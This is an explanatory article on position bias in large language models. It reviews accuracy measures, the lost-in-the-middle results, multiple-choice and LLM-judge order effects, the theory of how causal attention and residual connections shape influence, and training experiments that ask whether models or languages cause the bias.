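# Position bias in large language models: does it come from the model or from the language?

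## What position bias is, and how a model or a language could cause it

Position bias in a large language model is a systematic change in the model's performance, or in the choice it makes, when the same content moves to another place in the prompt. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) tested several small open models on Hindi questions, each with five short Wikipedia passages, and changed only the position of the passage that held the answer. When that passage moved from first to last, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, fell from 72.9% to 64.4%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, rose from 61.9% to 64.3%. The same move in the same language therefore had opposite effects on the two models.

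Here the models differed but the language stayed the same. One can also test a single model in different languages, and a full account of position bias has to include how much the model and the language each contribute.

### Definition and measures

Suppose a model is tested on a dataset of questions with known answers, and each prompt contains N passages, exactly one of which is relevant. The model's expected accuracy a(i) is the probability that it correctly answers a question drawn from the dataset when the relevant passage is in place i. Menschikov and colleagues say a model has a position bias toward place i over place j if a(i) > a(j).

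Two numbers summarize how accuracy varies across positions. The position gap, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, is accuracy at the best position minus accuracy at the worst, max a(k) − min a(k), in percentage points. The start-minus-end difference is a(1) − a(N). A positive value means an early preference, or primacy (better use of information near the start), and a negative value means a late preference, or recency (better use of information near the end). In the Hindi case, Llama has a start-minus-end difference of +8.5 and Qwen has one of −2.4. Qwen's position gap is larger, at 3.4, because of its 60.9% accuracy with the passage in the middle.

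Neither measure is enough on its own. A model that does equally well at both ends and badly in between has a start-minus-end difference of zero. The position gap detects that dip, but it can never be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero, and this effect tends to grow with the number of positions tested. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the accuracy at each position has a standard error of about two percentage points. Both measures also depend on how hard the test is. A model that correctly answers 95% of the English questions and 50% of the Hindi ones has much more room to show a gap in Hindi, whatever the reason for its lower accuracy.

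### Lost in the middle

The term "position bias" is older than language models. Search engine researchers used it for the effect that a document's place in the results has on users, regardless of its relevance. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shaped how position bias in language models is now studied.

They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer, and put that paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, passages that do not contain the answer. A retrieval program had picked the distractors for their closeness to the question, so they were tempting ones. For "who got the first nobel prize in physics", the prompt might include passages on Asian Americans in science and on the physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer, next to the list of laureates that names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. Liu and colleagues counted a response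 as correct if it contained an accepted answer. Then they moved the answering paragraph and ran the test again. With twenty documents, accuracy in percent came out as follows (the last two columns follow from the others):

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Position gap | Start minus end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 | +12.6 |
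| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 | +13.6 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 | −2.6 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 | −0.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 points when the answering paragraph moved from first place to tenth. The model answered 56.1% of the questions from memory without any documents, so it did worse with the answer in tenth place than with no documents at all. When the prompt contained only the answering paragraph, accuracy reached 88.3%, which shows that the model could use the paragraph but often failed to when it was in the middle of many others. "Lost in the middle" refers to this U-shaped pattern, in which a model uses information in the middle of the prompt worst. Liu and colleagues compared it to the serial-position effect in psychology, in which people remember the first and last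 items of a list best.

The result is famous because of GPT-3.5-Turbo's curve. The curves for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct are much flatter, and LongChat's accuracy hardly recovers when the answer is at the end. All the questions were in English, so the gaps of 4 to 22 points among models appeared within a single language.

Liu and colleagues also ruled out some simple explanations. The distractors were in order of relevance, like search results, and a model might have learned to favor the top of such a list. But accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve when the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. When they replaced the tempting distractors with random Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose at every position, but the dip in the middle remained.

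Their other experiment bears more directly on language. Instead of passages, the prompt held 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model was given one identifier and had to return its partner. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle, and with 300 pairs the long-prompt version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position. Random identifiers have no grammar or word order, so accuracy can dip in the middle even without passages of natural language. The models were trained on natural language, though, and could have learned the bias from it.

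Newer models do better on this kind of test. Li and colleagues repeated the twenty-document design and found an English position gap of 2.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy varied even less with position in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random, which makes the newer models look slightly better in comparison with those from 2023. Position still has large effects on other tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested models on school maths problems placed in prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The models could solve such problems when a copy was at the end, but with a single copy in the middle, Kimi k2.5 solved 40% and MiMo-v2-Flash 22%. Adding a second copy, also in the middle, raised these figures to 92% and 70%, while a Qwen model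 stayed at 4%.

### Other forms

The U-shaped curve is one of several patterns. The tests in *HELMET* (2024), which used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, mostly showed a preference for later positions. Llama-3 models still tended to favour the start, yet in long prompts accuracy was often higher in the middle than at the start. The pattern also depends on the task. On the word and paragraph tasks of *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for long prompts, accuracy was lowest in the middle, but on a task that asks for a missing sentence, most models did best there. The paper attributes this peak to shallow cues, such as words shared with the neighbouring text, rather than to good comprehension of the middle. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise reports that the bias varies with the model, prompt length and task. It cites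 a finding that the bias becomes marginal in practical retrieval systems, where misleading passages also appear in the favoured positions.

Language models can prefer a particular answer option in multiple-choice tests. Li and colleagues made option A the correct answer to every question, then did the same with B, C and D. With five solved examples in the prompt, the small model Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B, while the gap for GPT-5.2 was 2.2 points. A model may prefer an option because of its letter or its place in the list. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) attribute most of the preference to the letter and find that the influence of place is less regular and varies by model and task. The experiments in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) cast doubt on that split. When the experimenters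 replaced the letters with rare symbols, the models' preferences changed unpredictably, and the effects of letter and place remained hard to separate. Because of this difficulty, multiple-choice tests provide weaker evidence about position than passage tests do.

Position bias also appears when a model judges two texts against each other. The standard check is to show the model the pair in both orders. If it picks whichever text comes first both times, it is choosing by position. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, did this with pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts changed when the order was swapped, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before the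 pair and the second when it came after.

The same model can favor the first position in one test and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its choice depended on the order in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 794 of its 908 order-dependent comparisons.

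The order of items in a prompt can also affect free writing. Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to describe a list of topics and changed the order of the list. The structure and coherence of the descriptions varied with a topic's position, and some models reordered topics or left them out.

### The parts of a transformer

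Nearly all these models are transformers, the design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A program called the tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units that the model processes, which are often words or parts of words. Tokenizers differ in how many tokens they produce. The twenty-document prompts of Liu and colleagues averaged 2,946 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3,465 for LongChat. The same passage can therefore be a different number of tokens from the end of the prompt for two models, and the distances are also longer in a language whose words break into more tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

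In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token. From every token's vector the layer computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value, by means of matrices that the model learned in training. The score s(i,j) between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key. The layer then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k))

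The new content for token i is the average of all the values, using these weights. Sometimes one token, usually the first, receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

The causal mask restricts the sum to k ≤ i, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A model learning to predict the next token needs this rule because otherwise it could look that token up. The rule treats positions unequally, since every token can draw on the first but no earlier token can draw on the last. When the question comes at the end of the prompt, it can draw on the passages, but they cannot draw on it. When Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the material, all their models became nearly perfect at matching identifiers but improved little at answering questions from the passages.

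Attention without a mask ignores the order of tokens because the score depends only on the two tokens' vectors, so a shuffled prompt would give the same outputs in shuffled order. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) explains that the design therefore needs an extra representation of position, called the positional encoding. One method, ALiBi, subtracts from each score an amount proportional to the distance i − j, which directly favours nearby tokens. The more common method, RoPE, rotates the query of token i by an angle proportional to i and the key of token j by one proportional to j. A dot product depends on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. Rotation keeps the lengths the same and shifts the angle by an amount proportional to i − j, so the score reflects distance. RoPE does this for many pairs of coordinates, some of which rotate faster than others.

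A residual connection adds each token's input vector to the result of the attention step: output = input + attention(input). Each token therefore keeps some of its own information, however much the layer mixes in from other tokens.

### Candidate causes

A model's architecture could cause position bias, because the causal mask treats early and late tokens differently even before training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that stacked causal layers favour the earliest tokens. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, derive opposing biases toward the end from residual connections and from encodings that favour nearby tokens. An early experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggested that the mask matters. They tested Flan-UL2, which reads its input through an encoder, a stack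 of layers without a causal mask. Its position gap was only 1.9 points on prompts no longer than those in its training, but the U-shaped pattern returned on longer prompts. Flan-UL2 was also trained differently from the other models, so the lack of a mask may not fully explain the small gap. These architectural features alone do not determine the direction of the bias, since Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 both combine a causal mask, RoPE and residual connections but show opposite biases in Hindi.

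Training data could also cause position bias. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) hypothesizes that long training texts rarely teach a model that the crucial fact may be at any position. After further training on generated questions whose answers depend on segments of about 128 tokens inside contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Mistral-7B lost much less information in the middle. Only the training data changed, so the architecture alone does not determine the size of the loss. The result is weaker evidence about what caused the loss, because further training could reduce it even if the original training data did not cause it.

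Developers tune a model to follow instructions after its main training, and this could also introduce a position bias, because instructions in the tuning data often come at the start. Liu and colleagues compared MPT-30B before and after such tuning. Both versions showed the U-shaped pattern, and tuning reduced the gap between positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. In the Llama-2 family, tuning halved a 20-point gap in the 13-billion-parameter model and changed little in the 70-billion one. Size affected the shape more than tuning did. The 7-billion model was biased only toward the end of the input, with or without tuning, while the two larger models did well at both ends. Tuning is therefore a poor explanation for the U in those models, but it could still add a bias of its own. Developers often tune with a reward model, a second model that scores responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026)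 found position bias in strong reward models and warns that tuning could pass it on.

The language of the prompt could also cause position bias. Languages differ in word order, in script and in how much grammar a single word expresses, and any of these differences might change which positions a model uses well. The same five passages can also take more tokens in one language than in another.

### Why model and language overlap

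A language can affect position bias through its structure or through its share of the training data. Its structure includes its grammar, word formation and script, which would stay the same even if every model had learned from equal amounts of every language. Its share matters because a model may handle Hindi prompts differently if it has read little Hindi, and in particular few long Hindi texts. A low share is a fact about the model's training, and a developer could change it by adding more Hindi text. It looks like a property of the language because its effect shows up when the prompt changes language.

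Web text is very unevenly divided among languages. Common Crawl, whose copies of the web are used in many training sets, describes English as overrepresented in its data. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists 49.5% of websites as English in August 2026, 6.0% as Spanish and 5.9% as German. These figures are only a rough guide to a given model's training data, since developers filter and reweight the text.

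Research on general performance shows how easily the effects of a language's structure can be confused with those of its share of the training data. Language models often do worse on agglutinative languages, which build words from long chains of endings, than on fusional ones, where a single ending carries several meanings. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, concluded that most of this gap came from the amount of training data. Languages need different numbers of bytes, the units of computer storage, to express the same content, so a training set of fixed size in bytes holds less content in some languages than in others. Arnett and Bergen examined models whose developers had corrected for this by giving a language that needs three times as many bytes as English 30 megabytes of text where English got 10, and the gap disappeared.

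*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) objects to their conclusion. The corrected models also differed from the earlier ones in vocabulary size, training text and the set of languages, and any of these changes could have closed the gap. The objection leaves the cause open rather than restoring the structural explanation. Neither work measured position bias, but researchers who study it across languages face the same difficulty, and they usually know less about what went into the models.

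Suppose a model has a start-minus-end difference of +2 in English and +9 in Hindi. If Hindi's structure is the cause, other models should also show some shift in Hindi. If the cause is a low share of Hindi in the training data, the shift should be large in models trained on little Hindi and small in those trained on a lot. This second pattern would be an interaction, the part of a result that depends on the combination of model and language and not on either alone. But the two causes can produce similar results. Most developers train on far more English than Hindi, so an effect of low share can recur across models and look like a property of Hindi. Structure can also produce an interaction, because one tokenizer may cut Hindi words into many more pieces than another does. Separating the causes cleanly would require models of one design, each trained on a different language with the same amount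 of content, and a test that moves the same passages through the same positions in every language.

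## What the mathematics of attention predicts

A causal mask works the same way in every language and under almost any weights, so researchers can study its effect mathematically before choosing training data or a prompt. To study position bias, they calculate how much each token in the prompt contributes to the last token's vector, which the model uses to predict the next token. This gives each position a share of influence, and the shares add up to 1.

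### Why a causal mask favours early tokens

Suppose a model has only attention layers, with no positional encoding or residual connections, and each token in a four-token prompt spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Token 1 then gives all its attention to itself, token 2 gives half each to tokens 1 and 2, token 3 gives a third to each of the first three tokens, and token 4 gives a quarter to each of the four.

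After one layer, the last token's vector contains a quarter of each token. In the second layer it again averages four vectors, but these are now mixtures. The vector at position 1 still consists entirely of token 1, the one at position 2 is half token 1, the one at position 3 a third and the one at position 4 a quarter. Token 1 therefore ends up with a share of

¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52

Token 2 is absent from the first of those mixtures, so its share is ¼ × (½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.27. Similarly, token 3 gets about 0.15 and token 4 about 0.06. The first token therefore has about eight times the influence of the last, although attention was even in both layers.

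Each position's influence on the last token can be calculated with a random walk that starts at the last token and goes back one layer at a time. At each layer, the walk steps to one of the tokens that the current token draws on, with a probability equal to the attention weight. It can move to an earlier token or stay in place but can never move forward, so a walk that reaches token 1 stays there. Each position's share of the influence is the probability that the walk ends at that position. With even attention, the average distance from the first token halves at every step. In a prompt of 2,048 tokens, that distance falls to one token after 11 layers, and even a small model such as Qwen2-0.5B has 24 layers.

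Wu and colleagues proved that the same thing happens when attention is uneven. Let A⁽ᵗ⁾ be the matrix of attention weights in layer t, counting from zero, and let P⁽ᵗ⁾ = A⁽ᵗ⁾ ⋯ A⁽⁰⁾ be the product over all layers so far. Its entry P⁽ᵗ⁾(i,j) is the share of token j in token i. Their Theorem 4.1 has two parts. For every token i,

P⁽ᵗ⁾(i,1) → 1 as t → ∞

and for every later position j, with 1 < j ≤ i,

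P⁽ᵗ⁾(i,j) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The first token eventually takes all the influence, and the share of every other token shrinks exponentially with depth.

The exponential in the attention formula never produces an exact zero. Under the theorem's assumption that the model's matrices stay within fixed bounds, every permitted attention weight is therefore at least some constant ε. Every token from position j onward then places at least (j − 1)ε of its attention on the tokens before position j. Influence that moves to those earlier tokens cannot return to later ones, so the share at position j and beyond shrinks by at least that proportion in each layer. In the four-token example, ε is ¼, so the share outside the first token can be at most (¾)² ≈ 0.56 after two layers. The actual share is 0.48.

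The theorem covers any text and any weights within the bounds, but it describes a limit at infinite depth. The guaranteed speed of convergence can be very low, because ε cannot exceed 1/N in a prompt of N tokens and is far smaller in a trained model that concentrates its attention on a few tokens.

Wu and colleagues extend the result to two other masks. The sliding-window mask, used in some models, lets each token attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, which slows the drift toward the start but does not stop it. The prefix mask lets every token in the prompt attend to the first K tokens, and influence gathers on those K tokens as a group. Both results fit earlier observations of attention sinks. In sliding-window models, the sink appeared on the first token of the whole prompt rather than of each window, and in prefix models it appeared on all the prefix tokens. Sinks also weakened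 when researchers replaced the exponential with ReLU, a function that can set a weight to exactly zero.

### The competing effect of positional encodings

ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance, works against this drift. With a slope of m per token, the weight that token i gives to token j shrinks by a factor of about e^(−m(i−j)), so in a single layer nearby tokens have the advantage. Over many layers the number of routes also matters. Information can travel from token j to token i, a distance of x = i − j, in many ways, depending on how much of the distance it covers in each layer. Every route covers the same total distance and so carries the same factor e^(−mx). With t + 1 layers there are C(t+x, x) routes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Wu and colleagues prove that the influence at distance x is, up to constant factors,

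C(t+x, x) · e^(−mx)

Going one token further back multiplies the number of routes by roughly (t + x)/x and the decay factor by e^(−m). The two effects balance when (t + x)/x = e^m, which gives the critical distance

x* = t / (e^m − 1)

Influence rises with distance up to x* and falls beyond it. With m = 0.8, the slope that Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, influence in a 32-layer model (t = 31) peaks about 25 tokens back, so tokens near the end of a long prompt have the most influence. With m = 0.01, the peak is about 3,080 tokens back, and in any shorter prompt the first token has the most influence. Real ALiBi models have no single x*, because each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own slope.

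RoPE is harder to analyse. Wu and colleagues assume that the model relies only on the coordinates that rotate most slowly, by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, and that each query and key point in nearly the same direction before rotation. Under these assumptions, attention falls off with the square of the distance, but slowly. The rotations of two tokens 1,000 positions apart differ by a tenth of a radian, which lowers the cosine in their score by only half a percent. As with ALiBi, more layers move the peak toward the start and a stronger decay moves it toward the end.

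Without those assumptions, RoPE can cause a position bias without consistently favouring early or recent tokens. *LLM Biases* (2026) writes the RoPE score as a sum of cosines whose sizes and starting angles depend on the content of the two tokens. This sum can rise or fall as the tokens get further apart.

None of this predicts the lost-in-the-middle effect. The formulas for ALiBi and for slow RoPE each have a single peak, at the start, at the end or somewhere between. They hold only up to constant factors, so they do not strictly rule out a dip in the middle, but nothing in them would cause one. With more layers, the peak moves toward the start until the first token dominates. Trained models with dozens of layers do not collapse onto the first token, and in the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, a U-shape appeared only when the training data favoured both ends.

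### What residual connections change

Herasimchyk and colleagues in February 2026, and a month later Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, treated this mismatch as an open problem and traced it to the missing residual connections. They replace the attention matrix A with

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it is, and λ is the weight on attention. Setting λ to 1 recovers the attention-only model. In the backward walk, a smaller λ means a greater chance of staying in place at each layer.

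With λ = ½ and two layers, the walk from the fourth token makes no attention step with probability ¼, one with probability ½ and two with probability ¼. No step leaves it at token 4, one step spreads it evenly over the four tokens, and two steps give the shares from the attention-only example. The last token's share is therefore ¼ + ½ × ¼ + ¼ × 0.06 ≈ 0.39, and the first token's is ½ × ¼ + ¼ × 0.52 ≈ 0.26. The two middle tokens get less than either end. One can repeat the calculation for deeper models:

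| Model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 2 layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| λ = ½, 2 layers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| λ = ½, 5 layers | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| λ = ½, 10 layers | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The U-shape is gone by the fifth layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the collapse depends on the sum of λ over all layers. If that sum grows without limit, as it does for any fixed λ above zero, the first token eventually has all the influence, but later tokens keep some if λ shrinks quickly enough with depth for the sum to stay finite. A residual connection of constant strength therefore only delays the collapse, and the shape of the curve in a real model depends on the total mixing across its layers.

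In models of finite depth, each further layer of causal attention moves influence toward the start, while a smaller λ or a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens moves it toward the end. The proofs assume that, for any k, a later token never gives the first k tokens a larger share of its attention than an earlier token does. When attention was averaged over many texts, the RoPE models examined violated this assumption in about 0.4% of comparisons, and the ALiBi models almost never did.

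These opposing effects can produce a U-shape but do not have to. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens, in which 98% of the third token's attention goes to the second and 99% of the second's goes to itself. With moderate mixing, the first token has 2% of the influence, the middle one 84% and the last 14%.

Huan and Yuan reach a similar conclusion with different mathematics in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026). They treat depth as continuous and follow how the output's sensitivity to each position changes during training. The causal mask can amplify sensitivity to early positions. The residual path can preserve a preference for the end that already exists at the output, but does not create one. They prove a U-shape only under further conditions on the strength of these paths. Chowdhury, by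 contrast, calls lost in the middle structurally inevitable in deep transformers, but his proof covers the special case of even attention, which describes an untrained model well.

### The untrained network

In a newly initialised model the queries and keys are random, so the scores are close to zero and each token spreads its attention almost evenly, as in the four-token example. Chowdhury derives the exact influence of every position in this case. For a long prompt, let x = j/N be a token's relative position. After H layers of attention without residual connections, the density of influence at x is

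(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, every position in the prompt has equal influence on the output. With two or more, influence grows without limit toward the start of the prompt and falls to zero at the end. Residual connections add a spike at the last token, with a share of (1 − λ)ᴴ, where H is the number of layers and 1 − λ is the weight of the residual connection in each layer. RoPE should make no difference before training, because rotating a random vector that has no preferred direction gives another such vector, so attention stays even on average.

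To test this, Chowdhury gave random weights to Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model with about 500 million parameters. He used inputs of 2,048 tokens and computed how strongly the output responds to a small change in each token's input vector. On a logarithmic scale, the results formed a lopsided U. Their rank correlation with his formula was 0.99, where 1 would mean that both put the positions in the same order. He then removed RoPE and got almost the same curve, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the two versions. Untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers, which encode position differently, also had the U-shape.

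This is strong evidence that neither training nor RoPE is necessary for a U-shaped influence curve. But the right arm of this U is only one token wide. With λ = ½, 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, the formula gives the last token about 85 times the share of the token before it. The last token's share is still about six in a hundred million, because almost all the influence is at the first few tokens. This spike at the last token is also in the wrong place to explain the accuracy curves of Liu and colleagues. Their prompts ended with the question, so the last token was not part of any passage, and its extra influence would not help the model use the last passage.

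Chowdhury then compared the untrained network with the released, fully trained Qwen2-0.5B, averaging across 200 texts from Natural Questions, which Liu and colleagues also used. The broad U-shape remained after training. The ratio of the highest to the lowest influence increased from about 100 to about 1,000, and the rise at the end widened from a single token to the last 10–15% of the prompt.

The trained model had also learned to respond to content. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, the trained model's influence curve had sharp spikes at the joins, while the untrained model's curve stayed smooth. He also trained a fresh copy of the network for 100 steps on 50 documents. Spikes appeared within about 50 steps, and the influence of the middle fell relative to that of the last token.

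Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not overcome the architecture's bias. In his measurements, training did not flatten the curve, but it changed it substantially. The dip became ten times deeper, and the end gained a broad region of high influence that the equations for even attention do not predict. Training on ordinary text could produce such a region by itself, because the most recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. The survival of a U-shape is therefore weak evidence that it has the same cause before and after training.

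### Predictions for trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their version of the theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, five using ALiBi and five using RoPE. They ran each model on three text collections, with texts cut to 256 tokens. In every layer, they estimated λ by comparing the sizes of the vectors on the residual and attention paths. They then multiplied the layers together to get a predicted influence curve. To get the actual curve, they measured how much small changes in each token's input vector changed the probability of the predicted next token.

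The error in each prediction is how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Without residual connections (λ = 1), the average error was 0.62. A fixed λ of ½ reduced it only to 0.60, as expected if that much mixing over dozens of layers pushes nearly all influence to the start of the prompt. With the measured λ, the average error fell to 0.09, and the error was the smallest of the three in all 30 settings. These predicted curves were broad and often U-shaped, like the measured ones.

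The result also held under other conditions. With 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. The researchers also measured influence by setting one token's input vector to zero and recording the change in the output. With this method, the average error was 0.10. The two measurements differed by 0.06, so some of the error may come from the measurements rather than the theory.

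In six of the models, they also multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and used the theory to predict how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change. Weaker attention should move influence toward the end, and stronger attention should move it toward the start. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted. In Qwen2.5 7B, multiplying by 0.8 raised the last 26 tokens' share of influence by 2.2 percentage points, while the theory predicted 5.3. This test is better evidence than the match between curves because it shows that the balance between attention and the residual path affects the position of influence in a trained model.

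It is less clear whether these results reveal the effect of architecture. Chowdhury objects that the argument is partly circular, since λ comes from trained networks. Herasimchyk and colleagues did not fit λ to the influence curves, so their prediction of those curves is genuine. But the model still learned λ, and a different training run could produce different values. The RoPE predictions also depend on training in another way. For ALiBi, the researchers could remove all content from the attention scores and keep only the mask and the slopes. Doing this with RoPE would also remove the position signal, so they used each model's own attention, averaged over many texts, which includes any attention patterns the model learned in training.

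### From influence to accuracy, languages and particular models

A token has influence if changing it changes the output, whether or not the model uses it correctly. An attention sink can have great influence regardless of its meaning. A name in the middle of a prompt may have little influence on average and still determine the answer when the user asks for it. Chowdhury does not claim that his measure captures retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to the lost-in-the-middle effect for future work. The effects also differ greatly in size. Influence varied by a factor of about 1,000 across positions in the trained Qwen2-0.5B, while in Liu and colleagues' twenty-document test, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy at its worst position was 71% of its accuracy at its best. These are different models, but the contrast suggests that a model can often use information from positions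 with little average influence.

Another weakness of measurements on running text is that high influence near the end may reflect the relevance of recent words rather than position bias. Separating the two requires moving the same content to different positions, as retrieval tests do.

The formulas leave out the content of the tokens, so language can change their predictions only by changing the number of tokens. Suppose a prompt takes 3,000 tokens in English and 6,000 in a language whose words are split into more tokens. With even attention and no positional encoding, influence depends almost entirely on relative position, so a passage a third of the way through has about the same influence in both versions. With ALiBi, the critical distance x* is a fixed number of tokens. For 32 layers and a slope of 0.01, x* is about 3,080, which puts the peak at the first token of the English prompt but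 near the middle of the longer one. An early preference could therefore weaken in a language that needs more tokens, even if the language has no other effect. None of these papers tests this prediction by comparing languages. With RoPE, the theory gives a weaker decay and no certain direction, so the effect of a longer prompt is less clear.

Position bias may also depend on the type of word, which the formulas don't account for. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* compared word types in four models. The preference for late positions was stronger for function words, such as articles and prepositions, than for content words through most of the layers, and the preference for early positions was stronger for content words. Languages differ in how much grammar they express with separate function words, so prompts with the same number of tokens could have different influence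 curves in different languages.

The equations also do not determine which end a particular model prefers. In Hindi, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 prefer opposite ends. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* found a clear preference for the start in the first layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but a consistently weak one in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. In the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues, such differences must come from the number of layers, λ or the attention weights. A developer chooses the number of layers, but training sets the final values of λ and the attention weights, so researchers have to measure them in the finished model before the theory can predict anything about it.

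## Training models from scratch to see what data does

The training data may therefore determine which positions a model favours. Researchers can check this directly by training the same network several times on data that differ only in where the useful information appears, then testing each copy for position bias.

### Small networks that match items

Wu and colleagues trained networks of a few attention layers from scratch. Every input was a row of eight items, each followed by its label, with a query at the end. The network had to return the label of the item in the same class as the query. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, so the task contained no language. The test used classes that were absent from training, so the network could answer only by finding the matching item in the row.

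To measure position bias, the researchers put the same item in two positions and counted the label at one position as correct, then the label at the other. The items were identical, so any difference in accuracy had to come from position.

In the first experiment, the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. The networks still preferred early items, and the preference grew with the number of layers under every positional encoding. It was mostly a preference for the first position, since the gap between middle and last was much smaller. ALiBi and RoPE both weakened the preference, ALiBi far more than RoPE. The networks were therefore biased even with balanced data, as the causal-mask theorem would suggest, but the bias was not U-shaped.

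When the matching item in the training data was always either first or last, with equal probability, two-layer networks with a positional encoding showed the U-shape. They did well at both ends, slightly better at the start, and badly in the middle. They learned to prefer both ends with or without a causal mask, but a network with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to prefer only the start. When the match was always first, always in the middle or always last, networks with a positional encoding learned to prefer that position and showed no U-shape.

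Training never required these networks to use the middle of the input, so their poor use of it is unsurprising. The experiment shows that skewed data can produce a U-shape even without a causal mask. It does not show whether natural text is skewed in this way, and Wu and colleagues say that the positional structure of natural text "remains unclear".

### Lists of 64 words

A U-shape can also arise from data that never favour the start. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from random weights. The models learned memory tasks from psychology, using 100,000 lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns.

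In free recall, the model has to repeat the whole list in any order, so every item matters equally. In running span, the list ends with a cue that gives a number n between 1 and 7, and the model has to return the last n items. It needs the last item in every trial and the seventh from the end only when n is 7, and it never needs the first 57 items. In the combined task, the model has to return the last n items and then the whole list.

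All three models learned free recall almost perfectly at every position, so their accuracy showed no position bias. They did show a bias in the order of recall, tending to start with the first items and continue in the original order, even though the training answers listed the items in random orders. Running span produced a preference for late items, as expected, since it tests only the end of the list.

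After training on the combined task, both GPT-2 models had a U-shaped accuracy curve when they repeated the whole list. The higher accuracy at the end of the list has an obvious source in the training data, where the last seven items are requested more often than the rest. The data don't explain the higher accuracy at the start, because the task gives the first item no more weight than the thirtieth. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to the way these models process text in order. In Wu and colleagues' first experiment, a preference for early positions likewise remained after training on balanced data, so the higher accuracy at the start seems to come from the model's design.

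Llama 3.2 remained nearly perfect on the combined task, although it too began recalling from both ends of the list. Salvatore and colleagues attribute its performance to the model's greater complexity. But GPT-2 Large is not much smaller, and the two models encode position differently, so size is only one possible explanation.

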